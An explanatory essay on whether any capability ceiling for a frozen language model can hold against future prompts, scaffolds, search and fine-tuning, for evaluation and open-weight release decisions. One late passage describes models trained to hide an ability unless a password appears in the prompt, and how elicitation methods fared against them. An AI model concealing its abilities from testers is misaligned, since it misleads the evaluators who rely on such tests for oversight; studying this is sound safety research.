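# Can Any Capability Bound for a Fixed Model Hold Across All Future Inference Methods?

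## Fixed models, inference methods and the bound being sought

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developer trains it on a large collection of books, web pages and source code, which sets the values of its many numerical weights, or parameters. A model whose weights no longer change is called fixed, or frozen. People can still make a fixed model more useful by finding better ways to phrase a request, letting the model work for longer, running it many times and keeping the best answer, or connecting it to other programs. An inference method is any such procedure for getting results from a fixed model. The question is whether anyone can state an upper limit on what a fixed model can do that will still hold for inference methods nobody has invented yet.

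The answer matters most where a decision is hard to reverse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, says that nobody can recall a model's weights after release and that users can get around the built-in safeguards. A developer who publishes weights because the model failed a test of some dangerous skill is betting that no later method will bring the skill out. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn that a technique discovered after wide deployment may show that the safeguards were too weak. Other proposals would restrict computation itself. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, is concerned with AI systems that could replace people wholesale. The essay's proposals include a licence that lets a user run a model only for a set time, or a set number of operations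 or tokens, before needing new permission. An appendix gives an example with a limit of 10^27 arithmetic operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it. Whether a limit on computation also limits ability depends on whether somebody can prove a bound that ties one to the other.

### From weights to text

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by their total gives the next-token probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, as set out in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of inference methods (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024).

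To produce text, a program picks a token, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature, written τ, makes the draw more or less adventurous. The program divides every logit s by τ before exponentiating:

probability of token i = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

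Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 1. The token with the higher logit has a probability of 88% at temperature τ = 0.5, 73% at τ = 1 and 62% at τ = 2. As τ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, and at very high temperatures all tokens become about equally likely.

The exponential in the formula is never zero, so under plain sampling every token has some chance of being chosen at every step, and every finite string has some chance of being produced. (Several common sampling rules discard the least probable tokens, which puts some strings out of reach.) Under plain sampling, a model therefore has a tiny chance of giving the right answer to almost any question with a short answer, however little its training had to do with the subject. So a useful upper limit has to specify a probability of success, and saying that a model "cannot" answer a question is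 usually too strong.

### What can vary while the weights stay the same

The prompt is the text that a user or a program gives the model to continue. It may contain only the question, or it may add worked examples, an instruction to write out intermediate steps, or a hint. The sampling rule and the number of attempts can also change. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on the computational work behind capable performance, compares a model whose independent attempts succeed one time in ten with another that succeeds two times in five. For a 90% chance of at least one success, the weaker model needs 22 attempts and the stronger needs 5. Extra attempts help only if some procedure, called a checker, can tell the good answer from the bad ones. For computer code, the checker may be a set of software tests.

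A scaffold is the program around the model. It builds the prompts, stores the outputs and determines what runs next. Welleck and colleagues give an example in a few lines of code for proving a theorem. The code prompts the model for five proofs by contradiction and five by induction, then prompts it with all ten to choose the best. The user sees one answer from eleven calls to the same weights. A scaffold can also call tools, such as a calculator, a search engine or a program that checks proofs. All this uses inference compute, the computation that a model's operators use on a task, which they measure in tokens or arithmetic operations.

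In a system with so many parts, the phrase "what the model can do" is ambiguous. Sunehag resolves the ambiguity by drawing a system boundary. If the boundary encloses the whole workflow, an intermediate prompt that the scaffold writes is a product of the system's own computation. If it encloses only the model, the same prompt is input from outside. When people say that a model knows something, they sometimes mean the weights and sometimes the workflow, and the claim can be true of one but not the other.

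### Three example tasks

The first example is a code of twelve decimal digits, generated at random after the model's training and never published. The training data has no connection with the code, so a single guess is right one time in 10^12. If there is a checker, such as a lock that permits unlimited tries, a scaffold can run through all the candidates. Sunehag analyses a version of this task in binary digits, or bits, with a procedure that tests candidate strings in order until the checker accepts one. Each bit of a hint halves the search. In the decimal version, each digit of a hint cuts the search tenfold, so learning the first nine digits leaves a thousand candidates.

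Multiplying two 50-digit numbers is difficult in a different way. The question fully determines the answer, and the method is taught in school, but it takes 2,500 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions, and every step must be correct. If a model wrote out only the single-digit products and got each one right with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, it would get all of them right about 8% of the time. At 99.99% per product, it would do so about 78% of the time. A scaffold that rechecks each step could raise that rate further, and a scaffold with a calculator makes the task trivial.

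The remaining task is to prove a mathematical statement of unknown difficulty. If the proof is in a formal language, a program can easily check whether it is correct, but nobody knows how long the shortest proof is, or whether one exists. Attempts can use enormous budgets. Sunehag describes a September 2026 report by OpenAI that roughly 10,000 agents (copies of a model working through scaffolds) had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. A tester who had allowed a thousandth of those tokens might well have recorded a failure, which would have been little evidence of what the model could do with the full budget.

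### The claim under test

For a fixed model, the claim has this form:

> For task T, every method in class A that uses at most C compute succeeds with probability at most p.

T is the task and its rule for what counts as success. "Proves the statement" and "produces a proof that a named checker accepts" are different tasks if the checker has a bug. C is the most inference compute that a method may use on one run of the task, including discarded drafts and checking. The probability p is taken over the random draws in sampling and, if T is a family of problems such as "two random 50-digit numbers", also over the choice of problem. A number p that makes the claim true is a capability ceiling for T, A and C. The smallest such number is the most informative, since p = 1 always makes the claim true.

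Most of the difficulty comes from A, the method class. It is defined by how much compute its methods may use, what access they have to the model (text only, or also the logits or the weights), and what outside information they may bring in. Outside information is any information that contributes to the answer but comes from neither the weights nor the task statement.

The claim fails without a limit on outside information. Suppose a twelve-digit code is fixed and A contains every possible prompt. One of those prompts contains the code, even if nobody knows which, and a model that can copy twelve digits will succeed with it nearly every time. The ceiling is then close to 1 even if the weights hold no information about the code. Sunehag prevents this by capping the length of the input, because a system given an input long enough to hold the finished answer would only have to read it out. Another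 remedy is to draw the code only after the method has been chosen and to give the method no access to it.

*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a theoretical preprint, distinguishes more computation from new information, which helps to keep A and C separate. Extra reasoning, search or verification makes fuller use of the information and tools a system already has, and is governed by C in the claim above. A new document, observation or tool changes what later computation has to work with, and falls under the definition of A. Features with the same product label can fall on either side. Retrieval, for example, is more computation when it sifts documents already within reach, but new information when it turns up a previously unavailable fact.

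Sunehag's formalism contains a closely related claim. Sunehag fixes a procedure, computes the probability that it gives an acceptable answer within a work budget, and takes the maximum over a class of admitted inputs. The claim here is harder to establish because A ranges over procedures as well as inputs, and some of those procedures are scaffolds that nobody has written yet. Sunehag gives a similar warning about the search for the secret string, noting that the counts hold for the procedure described and that a different method may solve the task faster.

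If testers try fifty methods on a task and the best succeeds 30% of the time, they can support the claim that every method tried so far succeeds at most 30% of the time by running each one often enough. The claim that every possible method in A succeeds at most 30% of the time also covers methods they have not tried. Apart from sampling error, their result shows only that the ceiling is at least 30%. Trying more methods can raise the best score but never lower it, so a longer list does not by itself establish that the best score is the ceiling.

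### What a success shows and what a failure shows

A model's success at a task establishes more about its capability than a failure does. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, hold that completing a task conclusively establishes the ability to do it, and they argue that evaluations cannot supply upper bounds. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, made a similar point about sampling in 2020. The same asymmetry appears in Sunehag's mathematics, which concerns the least work that suffices for a task. One successful run shows that this minimum is no greater than the work the run used. Showing that the minimum is above some level requires ruling out every run that succeeds with that much work or less, on every admitted input.

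One success shows conclusively only that the system, as it was run and with the information it had, had a probability of success above zero. It does not show that the system is reliable. If a model printed the twelve-digit code on its first attempt, the sensible conclusion would be that the code had leaked, since a leak is far more likely than a correct guess at odds of one in 10^12.

A single wrong answer doesn't necessarily show that an inference method doesn't work. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other possible explanations: an unlucky sample, an ambiguous question, or software that misread the model's output. Repeating the test reduces the chance that bad luck explains the failure. If a model fails in all of 128 independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true success rate is about 3/128, or 2.3%, by the calculation in *New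 Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how further training affects reasoning. This upper bound applies only to the success rate per attempt with that method. If the true rate were 2.3%, a hundred further attempts with a checker would have about a 90% chance of producing a correct answer.

Readers of published evaluations often cannot tell which method failed. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic evaluations of language models and found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning mode was on. In their view, a capability claim that omits the prompt, tools and other settings is really a claim about a testing configuration.

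Testers respond by putting more effort into elicitation, the search for an inference method, or a little extra training, that brings out what a model can do. Strictly, the extra training produces a new model because it changes the weights. Shah and colleagues expect there will always be another way to improve a model's score, so they see no clear point at which a developer has done enough.

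## What counts as an inference method

If the method class A has no limit on compute or outside information, almost no task with a correct answer has a ceiling below 1, regardless of the model's quality. This is because the definition of an inference method doesn't require the model to contribute to the answer.

### Methods that succeed without the model

A ceiling on the twelve-digit code task fails if a prompt happens to contain the code. It also fails if a scaffold discards the model's reply and prints the code from its own program text. The same method works for the mathematical statement if a proof exists, because some program prints that proof. Storing the answers does not work for multiplication, because there are about 8 × 10^99 ordered pairs of 50-digit numbers and no computer could store a table of their products.

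For multiplication, the scaffold can call a separate solver, such as a calculator, and the model at most copies the product. The solver could also be a theorem prover or a second, stronger language model. Engineers build useful systems this way, so excluding them all would be odd, but their successes may have little to do with the fixed model. Under Sunehag's system boundary, whatever lies inside gets the credit. A tester can also replace the model with a much weaker one as a control. If the success rate stays the same, the test has measured the solver's capability.

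Unlike these methods, universal search doesn't need an existing answer or solver. The computer scientist Leonid Levin published the idea in 1973. It solves any problem that has a solution, as long as a fast program can check proposed solutions. The introductory guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* starts with the case of two algorithms that might solve a problem, where nobody knows which is faster. A computer can run both at half speed and stop at the first answer, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster algorithm alone.

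Levin's search does the same with all possible programs at once. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes how it divides the time. A program p that is l(p) bits long gets a fraction 2^−l(p) of the total, so each extra bit of length halves a program's share. One practical schedule works in phases. In phase i, the search runs every program shorter than i bits for 2^(i−l(p)) steps and checks whatever comes out. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets 2. If no output passes the check, the next phase doubles every allowance. For every program p that solves the problem, the total time obeys

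search time ≤ 2^l(p) × (running time of p + time to check its output)

The constant factor in universal search, 2^l(p), doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but it can be enormous. If the shortest good program is 100 bits long, the factor is about 10^30, and a program that would finish in a million steps could take the search about 10^36 steps. At 10^20 steps per second, the rate in Aguirre's example of a limit on running a model, the search would take hundreds of millions of years.

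Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, doubts that the constant must be so large. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet prove hard theorems, which suggests to him that they have efficient and fairly universal guessing methods built in. He leaves open whether every algorithm for such problems can be made ten times faster on infinitely many inputs. Learning can shrink the constant. *The New AI*, which covers the same algorithm, writes the constant as 1/P(p), where P(p) is the probability that the search assigns to program p. It also describes a version that raises the probability of programs that have solved earlier problems. A language model could supply such probabilities. If blind search gave a useful program a probability of 10^−30 and a model gave it 10^−6, the search would be 10^24 times faster with the model. On a task with a checker,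 then, a good model shortens the search, which matters only if time is limited.

Universal search depends on being able to check answers. It can find the twelve-digit code only if there is a lock to test it on. It also helps little with multiplication, because checking a product takes about as long as computing it. Hutter's algorithm doesn't need a checker. It searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast, and it eventually runs at most about five times slower than the best program with such a proof. Its running time also includes an additive constant that grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

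### How a language model becomes a universal computer

Work by Dale Schuurmans and colleagues shows that the claim still fails even if the model must carry out every step. One might add this requirement on the grounds that these methods leave the model idle and so shouldn't count.

The work builds on the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite table of rules, an unlimited tape and a head that sits over one cell at a time. At each step, the rule for the machine's current state and the symbol under the head gives a symbol to write, a new state and a move of one cell left or right. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine's program from its tape. Under the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, this means it can run every algorithm. Neary and Woods found a universal machine, U15,2, with only 15 states and 2 symbols, and the proofs below all use it.

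A language model alone falls short of this. Its context window limits how many tokens it can take as input, so there are only finitely many possible windows, and with greedy decoding the same window always leads to the same next token. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, concludes that such a model is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 4,096 tokens allow 10^20,480 different windows, but even with that many states, a finite automaton can't do everything a computer with unlimited memory can. For instance, it can't check whether brackets match when they may be nested to any depth.

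Schuurmans supplied the missing memory externally. A small program stores pieces of text under names, fetches the next prompt, fills in stored values and calls the model, then uses simple pattern matching to save the output to memory. Fifteen prompts, one for each state of U15,2, make the model act as the machine's rule table. Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, could run this system with its weights unchanged. A year later, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) called this result weaker than it looked because the pattern matching did some of the computing.

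A newer construction drops the external memory and changes only how text flows through the model. Ordinary decoding reads the most recent tokens. In extended decoding, the window starts at the front of a long string, the model appends its output to the end, and the window moves forward one symbol. The string works as a queue, and everything between its front and back is memory. If the model always appends one symbol per step, the memory never grows beyond the length of the input. A full Turing machine needs memory that can grow without limit, which is possible if the model sometimes appends two.

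Such a system is a Lag system, a model of computation that Hao Wang introduced in 1963. In the version that Schuurmans and colleagues use, each rule matches the first two symbols in the queue and appends one or two symbols to the end. The system then deletes the first symbol. If the appended symbol is a copy of the deleted one, the queue rotates. To imitate a Turing machine, the system uses symbols that each encode the contents of one tape cell, the machine's state if the head is on that cell, and a marker that helps to move the head. As the queue rotates, most cells pass through unchanged, and a rule rewrites the cell under the head.

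Moving the head left takes far fewer calls to the model than moving it right. Each rule rewrites a cell based on that cell and its right-hand neighbour, so a marker can pass directly to the left but not to the right. To move the head right, the construction sends signals leftwards around the whole queue until they reach the right-hand neighbour from the other side. With n cells, a leftward move takes 2n calls and a rightward move takes n(n−1)² + 3n. For 100 cells, those totals are 200 and 980,400.

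Translating U15,2 in this way gave 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues wrote a system prompt, a fixed text at the start of every call, that contains copies of the entire rule set. With temperature zero and fixed random seeds, they checked that Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied each rule correctly. Every step of a computation uses one of these rules, so this finite check covers computations of any length.

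In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) repeated the proof with an open-weight model because outsiders could no longer test the Gemini version used in their earlier work. The new system had 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. An automated search, using feedback on the rules that had failed so far, found a system prompt that made Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct apply all of them correctly.

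Lewandowski and colleagues then tried networks with random weights and no training. In place of a prompt, they used a learned codebook, which represents each symbol as a list of numbers. Two helper networks adjusted the codebook, leaving the random network unchanged, until the random network turned the inputs of every rule into the right outputs. They tested three types of network from 30 random starting points. Every run succeeded at a width of 64 (64 numbers per symbol).

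### The network and the codebook

The amount of information in the rule table suggests that it is too strong to say a random network already contains a universal computer. Of the 1,857 rules, 1,843 produce one symbol and 14 produce two, for a total of 1,871 output symbols. Picking one symbol out of 249 takes log₂ 249, or about 7.96 bits, so the outputs take about 14,900 bits. Recording which 14 rules produce two symbols adds roughly another hundred, which brings the table to about 15,000 bits, or just under two kilobytes.

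For Llama-4, all of this is in the system prompt. The model has to find the matching rule and copy its output correctly in all 1,857 cases. This is a real skill, but a much narrower one than the phrase "can simulate any algorithm" suggests.

The random networks have no prompt, and their weights were set without using the rules, so the information about the rules must have come from the codebook. At a width of 64, a codebook for 249 symbols has about 16,000 numbers, enough to hold the whole table even at one usable bit per number. The network combines the two input symbols into one result, and the search for a codebook failed below a minimum width that depends on the type of network. But the network only mixes inputs in a fixed way, and the program is in the codebook. A corollary in the 2024 paper supports the same conclusion. With extended decoding, even a 4-gram model, which is only a table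 that predicts each token from the three before it, can simulate any Turing machine.

Describing the rules takes fewer than 15,000 bits, because they follow a pattern. U15,2 has 29 rules apart from the one that halts it. Each specifies one of 2 symbols, one of 2 directions and one of 15 states, so the whole machine takes about 170 bits to describe. A general recipe for turning Turing machines into Lag systems produces everything else. Somebody who already had the recipe would need only those 170 bits, so the amount of outside information in a method depends on what one takes as given.

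Lewandowski and colleagues argue that training improves a model's programmability, meaning how easily people can find a prompt that produces the behaviour they want, but doesn't create the model's computational power. In their view, if a trained model fails at a computable task, a suitable prompt exists in principle and the fault lies in the prompting. They apply this to published claims that language models can't plan or reason, though they grant that computational complexity limits what people can elicit in practice.

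This is correct as a statement about computability. But a capability ceiling concerns the rate of success within a budget, and universality doesn't determine how much computation a task takes or how reliably the model completes it. If each call to the model had a one-in-a-million chance of error, a single rightward move of the head on a 100-cell tape would succeed only about 38% of the time, and a useful program needs a great many moves. The proofs avoid this problem by making the model deterministic, so that a rule that passes once will always pass. It also matters who supplies the idea, because a prompt that makes the model carry out an algorithm has to contain the algorithm, or at least a way to find it.

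The program for universal search is short and mentions no particular task. A universal language model can run it, and so can a random network with its codebook. Given unlimited time, either one would solve every solvable task that has a checker, and the network would take part in every step. So neither requiring the model to do the work nor limiting outside information is enough to make the claim worth stating.

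### Charging for compute, information and access

Restricting A to the kinds of method people already use would make a ceiling easier to establish, but that ceiling wouldn't cover the methods that the question is about. Levin recalls an early mistake of this kind. In the 1950s the mathematician Sergey Yablonsky believed he had shown that a certain search problem can't be solved in less than exponential time. Andrey Kolmogorov rejected the claim because the proof considered only a specific type of algorithm.

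The alternative is to admit every method, known or unknown, and charge it for what it uses. The claim then reads:

> For task T, every method that uses at most C compute, at most B bits of outside information, and type-X access to the model succeeds with probability at most p.

Counting an inference method's compute deals with universal search, and counting its information deals with the scaffold that prints the answer, but counting only one of them leaves a loophole. The twelve-digit code, for example, takes about 40 bits to write down, and finding it with a lock to test it on takes up to 10^12 attempts, which is about 2^40. Levin's measure Kt puts both quantities on one scale. The Kt of a solution is the smallest value, over all programs that produce and check it, of the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so one bit of information counts the same as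 one doubling of compute. Printing the code adds about 40 to Kt through program length and little through running time, while searching for it adds little through length and about 40 through running time.

A method's length in bits is the length of the shortest message that would let somebody reproduce it, given the model and an agreed set of ordinary tools, such as a programming language. The tools need to be fixed when the claim is made. If they include a theorem prover, using it adds only the few bits needed to name it, whereas a theorem prover that somebody invents later adds the full length of its program. Counting bits this way lets a capability bound cover inventions that nobody has yet described.

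A good idea can be as short as the instruction "think step by step", which has 18 characters, or 144 bits in the usual encoding. There are 2^144 messages of that length, about 2 × 10^43. A budget B large enough for one short instruction therefore allows far more methods than anyone could test, so establishing the ceiling requires an argument that covers them all at once.

The information budget also limits what people can gain by preparing in advance. C counts only the compute for one run of the task, not the months a team may have spent looking for a good prompt. What the team learned can affect the run only through the prompt and the scaffold, and B caps their length. For example, the automated search for Llama-4's system prompt may have tried many versions, but only the final one counts toward the budget.

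A similar calculation works for fine-tuning, which is a small amount of further training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, imagine Alice and Bob starting with identical copies of a model and the same training procedure. Alice has a set of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends the answers one at a time, using a code based on the current model's predictions. If the model gives the right answer probability q, sending that answer takes −log₂ q bits. After each answer, both train their copies on it, so Bob ends up with Alice's trained model even though she never sends him any weights.

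The paper's central quantity, excess description length, is the length of Alice's whole message minus the number of bits the final model would need to encode the same number of fresh answers. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions. If the model guesses evenly on the first ten and has then learned the rule perfectly, the message is 10 bits long, new answers need no bits, and the excess is 10 bits. If the answers are coin flips, the message is 100 bits long, but new answers still need one bit each, so the excess is zero. The measure thus counts only the information that helps with new cases. A ceiling is safer if it counts the entire message, because the test might require memorised answers. The message length also excludes the questions, which Bob is given, although a careful choice of questions can carry information.

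Donoway and colleagues want to distinguish training that elicits an ability the model already has from training that teaches it a new one. The two cases can look identical before training, since the model fails the test in both. Eliciting an existing ability may need very little data.

Experiments suggest that training often needs to change little in a model to elicit a capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures this by the number of weights that the training may adjust. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. The pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model families and increases in inference compute. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits, about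 as much as 200 characters of plain text, and 10,000 hold at most 160,000 bits. With so little room for new information, the training is unlikely to have taught the models most of what they gained.

The experiments show how few parameters are enough with this kind of training, but they don't give a ceiling, because a better procedure might need fewer. Full fine-tuning, which sets the 100% mark, is only another method and could also fall short of what the model can do. And 1,600 bits could hold the answers to 1,600 yes-or-no questions, so a small bit count is reassuring only if nobody could have known the test questions during training.

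Limiting the information an inference method can supply does not rule out tasks that a short program can solve. Long multiplication, for example, takes only a few lines of code, which any sensible budget B would allow. The fair comparison for such tasks is with what the same budget achieves without the model. If the method can solve the whole task without the model, a high success rate is true of the system but uninformative about the weights.

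Inference methods also differ in how much access to the model they require. A user of a chat service sees only text. Some services also reveal the probabilities of the next token. A researcher who has the weights can compute both, and can also read or alter the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Each increase in access enlarges the class of methods, so the capability ceiling either stays the same or rises.

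Access to activations can improve results. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to identify which capabilities a request calls for. Across four open-weight models, the probes were right on 92% to 95% of the main test set. The same models, when prompted with the question and four worked examples, were right on 54% to 69%. This gap overstates what the activations contribute, because classifiers given only the text of the request, without activations from the studied models, reached 83% to 86%. On a second test set, which the paper describes as deceptive, the probes fell to between 58% and 62%, and the text-only classifiers fell to between 36% and 39%. The activations contained information that neither the models' own answers nor the text-only classifiers captured. A probe learns from labelled examples, so its parameters count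 towards B.

### Steering, long prompts and training at test time

These charges make it less important whether a method leaves "the same model" in some deeper sense. But the definition of a fixed model still needs a boundary, and several common techniques fall close to it.

Activation steering adds a chosen vector, or list of numbers, to a model's activations while it runs, leaving the stored weights unchanged. But adding the same vector at every position has exactly the same effect as adding a bias term to that layer, and a bias is a weight. Whether steering changes the model therefore depends on whether we count the vector as part of the model. Steering requires access to activations, and for a layer with 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, the vector carries up to about 65,000 bits. More access doesn't guarantee a better result. *The Elicitation Game* tested ways to bring out an ability that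 models had been trained to hide unless the prompt included a password. Without the password, fine-tuning worked best and prompting with examples worked fairly well, but activation steering was ineffective. This is evidence against the steering methods tested, though a better vector might still work.

The soft prompt is a similar hybrid. It consists of vectors that take the place of words at the start of the input. Training adjusts these vectors but not the model's weights. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research still classes it as fine-tuning in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, which contrasts fine-tuning with prompting and scaffolding. The label is a matter of convention and does not affect how many values are adjusted.

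A long prompt doesn't change the weights, but it can add more information than fine-tuning does. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries up to 16.6 bits, so a million-token prompt can hold over 16 million bits, about a hundred times as much as 10,000 adjusted parameters. Ordinary prose carries less per token, but the prompt would still hold more even at a much lower rate. It could contain a textbook, a set of solved examples or, as with Llama-4, the complete rules of a universal computer. It makes little sense to treat the fine-tuned model as new and the prompted model as unchanged, and then to attribute the prompted model's score to its weights alone.

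How much outside information a text adds depends on its source as well as its length, because the model may have written some of it. A transcript of the model's earlier reasoning takes compute to produce but adds no outside information, since anyone with the model, the method and the same random seeds could reproduce it. If a person reads a thousand such transcripts and keeps the best, that choice adds up to log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of outside information.

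Training at test time is the hardest case, because further training normally produces a new model. A program updates the weights while it works on a task, perhaps using practice problems the model has written, and then discards the changes. One of the untrained systems that Lewandowski and colleagues tested works similarly. It keeps its working memory in the weights of a small network, adjusts them as it reads each sequence, and resets them before the next. They still describe the language model as frozen, and compare this process to a recurrent network, whose internal state also changes during a sequence and resets before the next.

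A sensible rule is to check whether changes to the weights persist between tasks. If the weights return to their original values before every task, the temporary changes are working memory, much like text in the context window, and the model remains fixed. If the changes carry over, later tasks run on a different model. This rule works only if the bound also accounts for the resources a method uses. Otherwise, a program could restore the original weights and then, at the start of each task, train them on a library of solved problems. Under the repaired claim, that library counts towards B, the training counts towards C, and the method belongs only to classes with access to the weights.

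A company that offers its model only through a text service can prevent users from steering its activations or training it temporarily for a single task. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can do either, so a capability bound used to justify publishing them has to hold for those methods as well as for prompts.

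## What later methods have drawn from unchanged weights

Several times, testers have recorded a poor score for a language model and other people have then got a much better one from the same weights. These cases suggest that today's best scores will probably be beaten too, which is a reason to distrust any ceiling based on them. But some of the best-known cases offer weaker support, because the "before" and "after" scores come from different models or the new method supplied part of the answer.

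### A sentence added to the prompt

In July 2020, soon after OpenAI let outside users try its language model GPT-3, Gwern reminded them on Twitter that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In the great majority of cases where GPT-3 seemed to fail, Gwern eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, and concluded that the user had been at fault. Gwern was describing personal experience and gave no count of the cases. Researchers measured the same pattern in an experiment two years later.

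In 2022, language models did badly on word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question. The model then wrote out its reasoning, and a second prompt gave it the question and that reasoning and asked for the final answer. This technique is called zero-shot chain of thought, where "zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no worked examples. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, it raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on the MultiArith problem set and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The team used greedy decoding, so the gains did not come from lucky samples.

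Both scores came from the weights of text-davinci-002, a later relative of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Gwern had used different weights. Kojima and colleagues also report a large increase for the original GPT-3. That result fits the inductive argument better, because the weights dated from 2020 and the experiments from 2022.

The wording mattered a great deal. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone reached 57.5%, while "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly worse than adding nothing. A tester who had tried only a few unhelpful phrases would have seen scores level off just under 20%. The same sentence did little for small models, which is good evidence that the large models' weights supplied most of what was needed.

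Some of the gains were smaller than they looked. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the score rose from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when the team changed only the phrase that asks for the answer, the model scored 54.3% without any step-by-step reasoning. The starting score was low mostly because the original phrase was badly chosen. The same change of phrase raised the starting score on MultiArith only to 22.7%, so the gain there was real.

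People tried several methods besides step-by-step prompting on the same models. The scores below are for PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on GSM8K. Kojima and colleagues measured some of these scores themselves and took the rest from earlier papers.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question only | 12.5% |
| Worked examples that show only the answers | 17.9% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 43.0% |
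| Worked examples that show the reasoning | 56.9% |
| "Let's think step by step", taking the most common of many answers | 70.1% |
| Worked examples that show the reasoning, taking the most common of many answers | 74.4% |

The best later result is more than 56 points above the 17.9% in the second row, so 17.9% was not the model's ceiling. Part of the gain came from extra computation, because the last two methods run the model many times per question.

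### Gains measured in training compute

Ten points on one benchmark may be worth much more than ten points on another, so it is hard to tell from scores alone how much a method adds. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into training compute. They start with a model trained with compute C and compare its performance with and without the method. They then estimate C′, the training compute a model of the same family would need to match the improved performance without the method. The result is the compute-equivalent gain:

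compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

If the gain is 5, the method did as much for the benchmark score as training with five times the compute.

Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running experiments, for cases where a small model using the method beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the method's gain. On GSM8K, PaLM with 62 billion parameters improved more from worked examples of step-by-step reasoning than from growing to 540 billion parameters. Google had trained both sizes on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to size, and the gain was at least 540/62, or about 9.

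Most of the methods in their survey had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. But the survey includes methods that change the weights, and only the methods that leave them unchanged are direct evidence about a fixed model. Among these, adding a few solved examples to the prompt had a gain above 26 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, but only about 2 on two other benchmarks. Step-by-step reasoning had gains above 9 on many benchmarks. LATS, a scaffold that lets a model try out actions and search through the results, raised GPT-3.5's score above GPT-4's on a programming benchmark. Assuming GPT-4 took an estimated ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, the gain was above 10, though LATS used about 80 times the usual inference compute.

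Many of the larger figures involve fine-tuning. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and no gain on many other language tasks. Teaching GPT-3 to use a web browser gave a gain above 13 and used about 0.01% of the original training compute. Researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the model to rate 100 candidate solutions and submitted the highest-rated one, which gave a gain above 26 on a mathematics benchmark. The fine-tuned copy is a separate tool, so what it learned from fine-tuning counts as outside information.

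The measure also doesn't work when a model can't do a task at all without a scaffold, because there is no sensible starting score from which to calculate a gain. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no figure for many scaffolds, including agents that play Minecraft or carry out chemical experiments. A test of the bare model would be most misleading about its capability ceiling in these cases.

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate a trend from the survey, to see how much a leaked or published model might gain from methods developed in later years. In their line of best fit, the combined gain grows about tenfold per year. That figure includes gains from fine-tuning and relies on subjective guesses about how well the methods work together, and they consider the data insufficient.

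They also lowered some of the individual estimates. They reduced the estimated gain from step-by-step reasoning from above 9 to about 3, because a later paper that used more thoroughly trained models had found gains of only about 1.5 on several tasks. Davidson and colleagues also found smaller gains with newer models. So a method's past gain on one model is a poor guide to its gain on another.

### One model, two harnesses

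The choice of scaffold can still make a large difference to a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, so an AI system has to work out the rules and goals by playing. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds. The model scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, confirms that both scores are for the same model.

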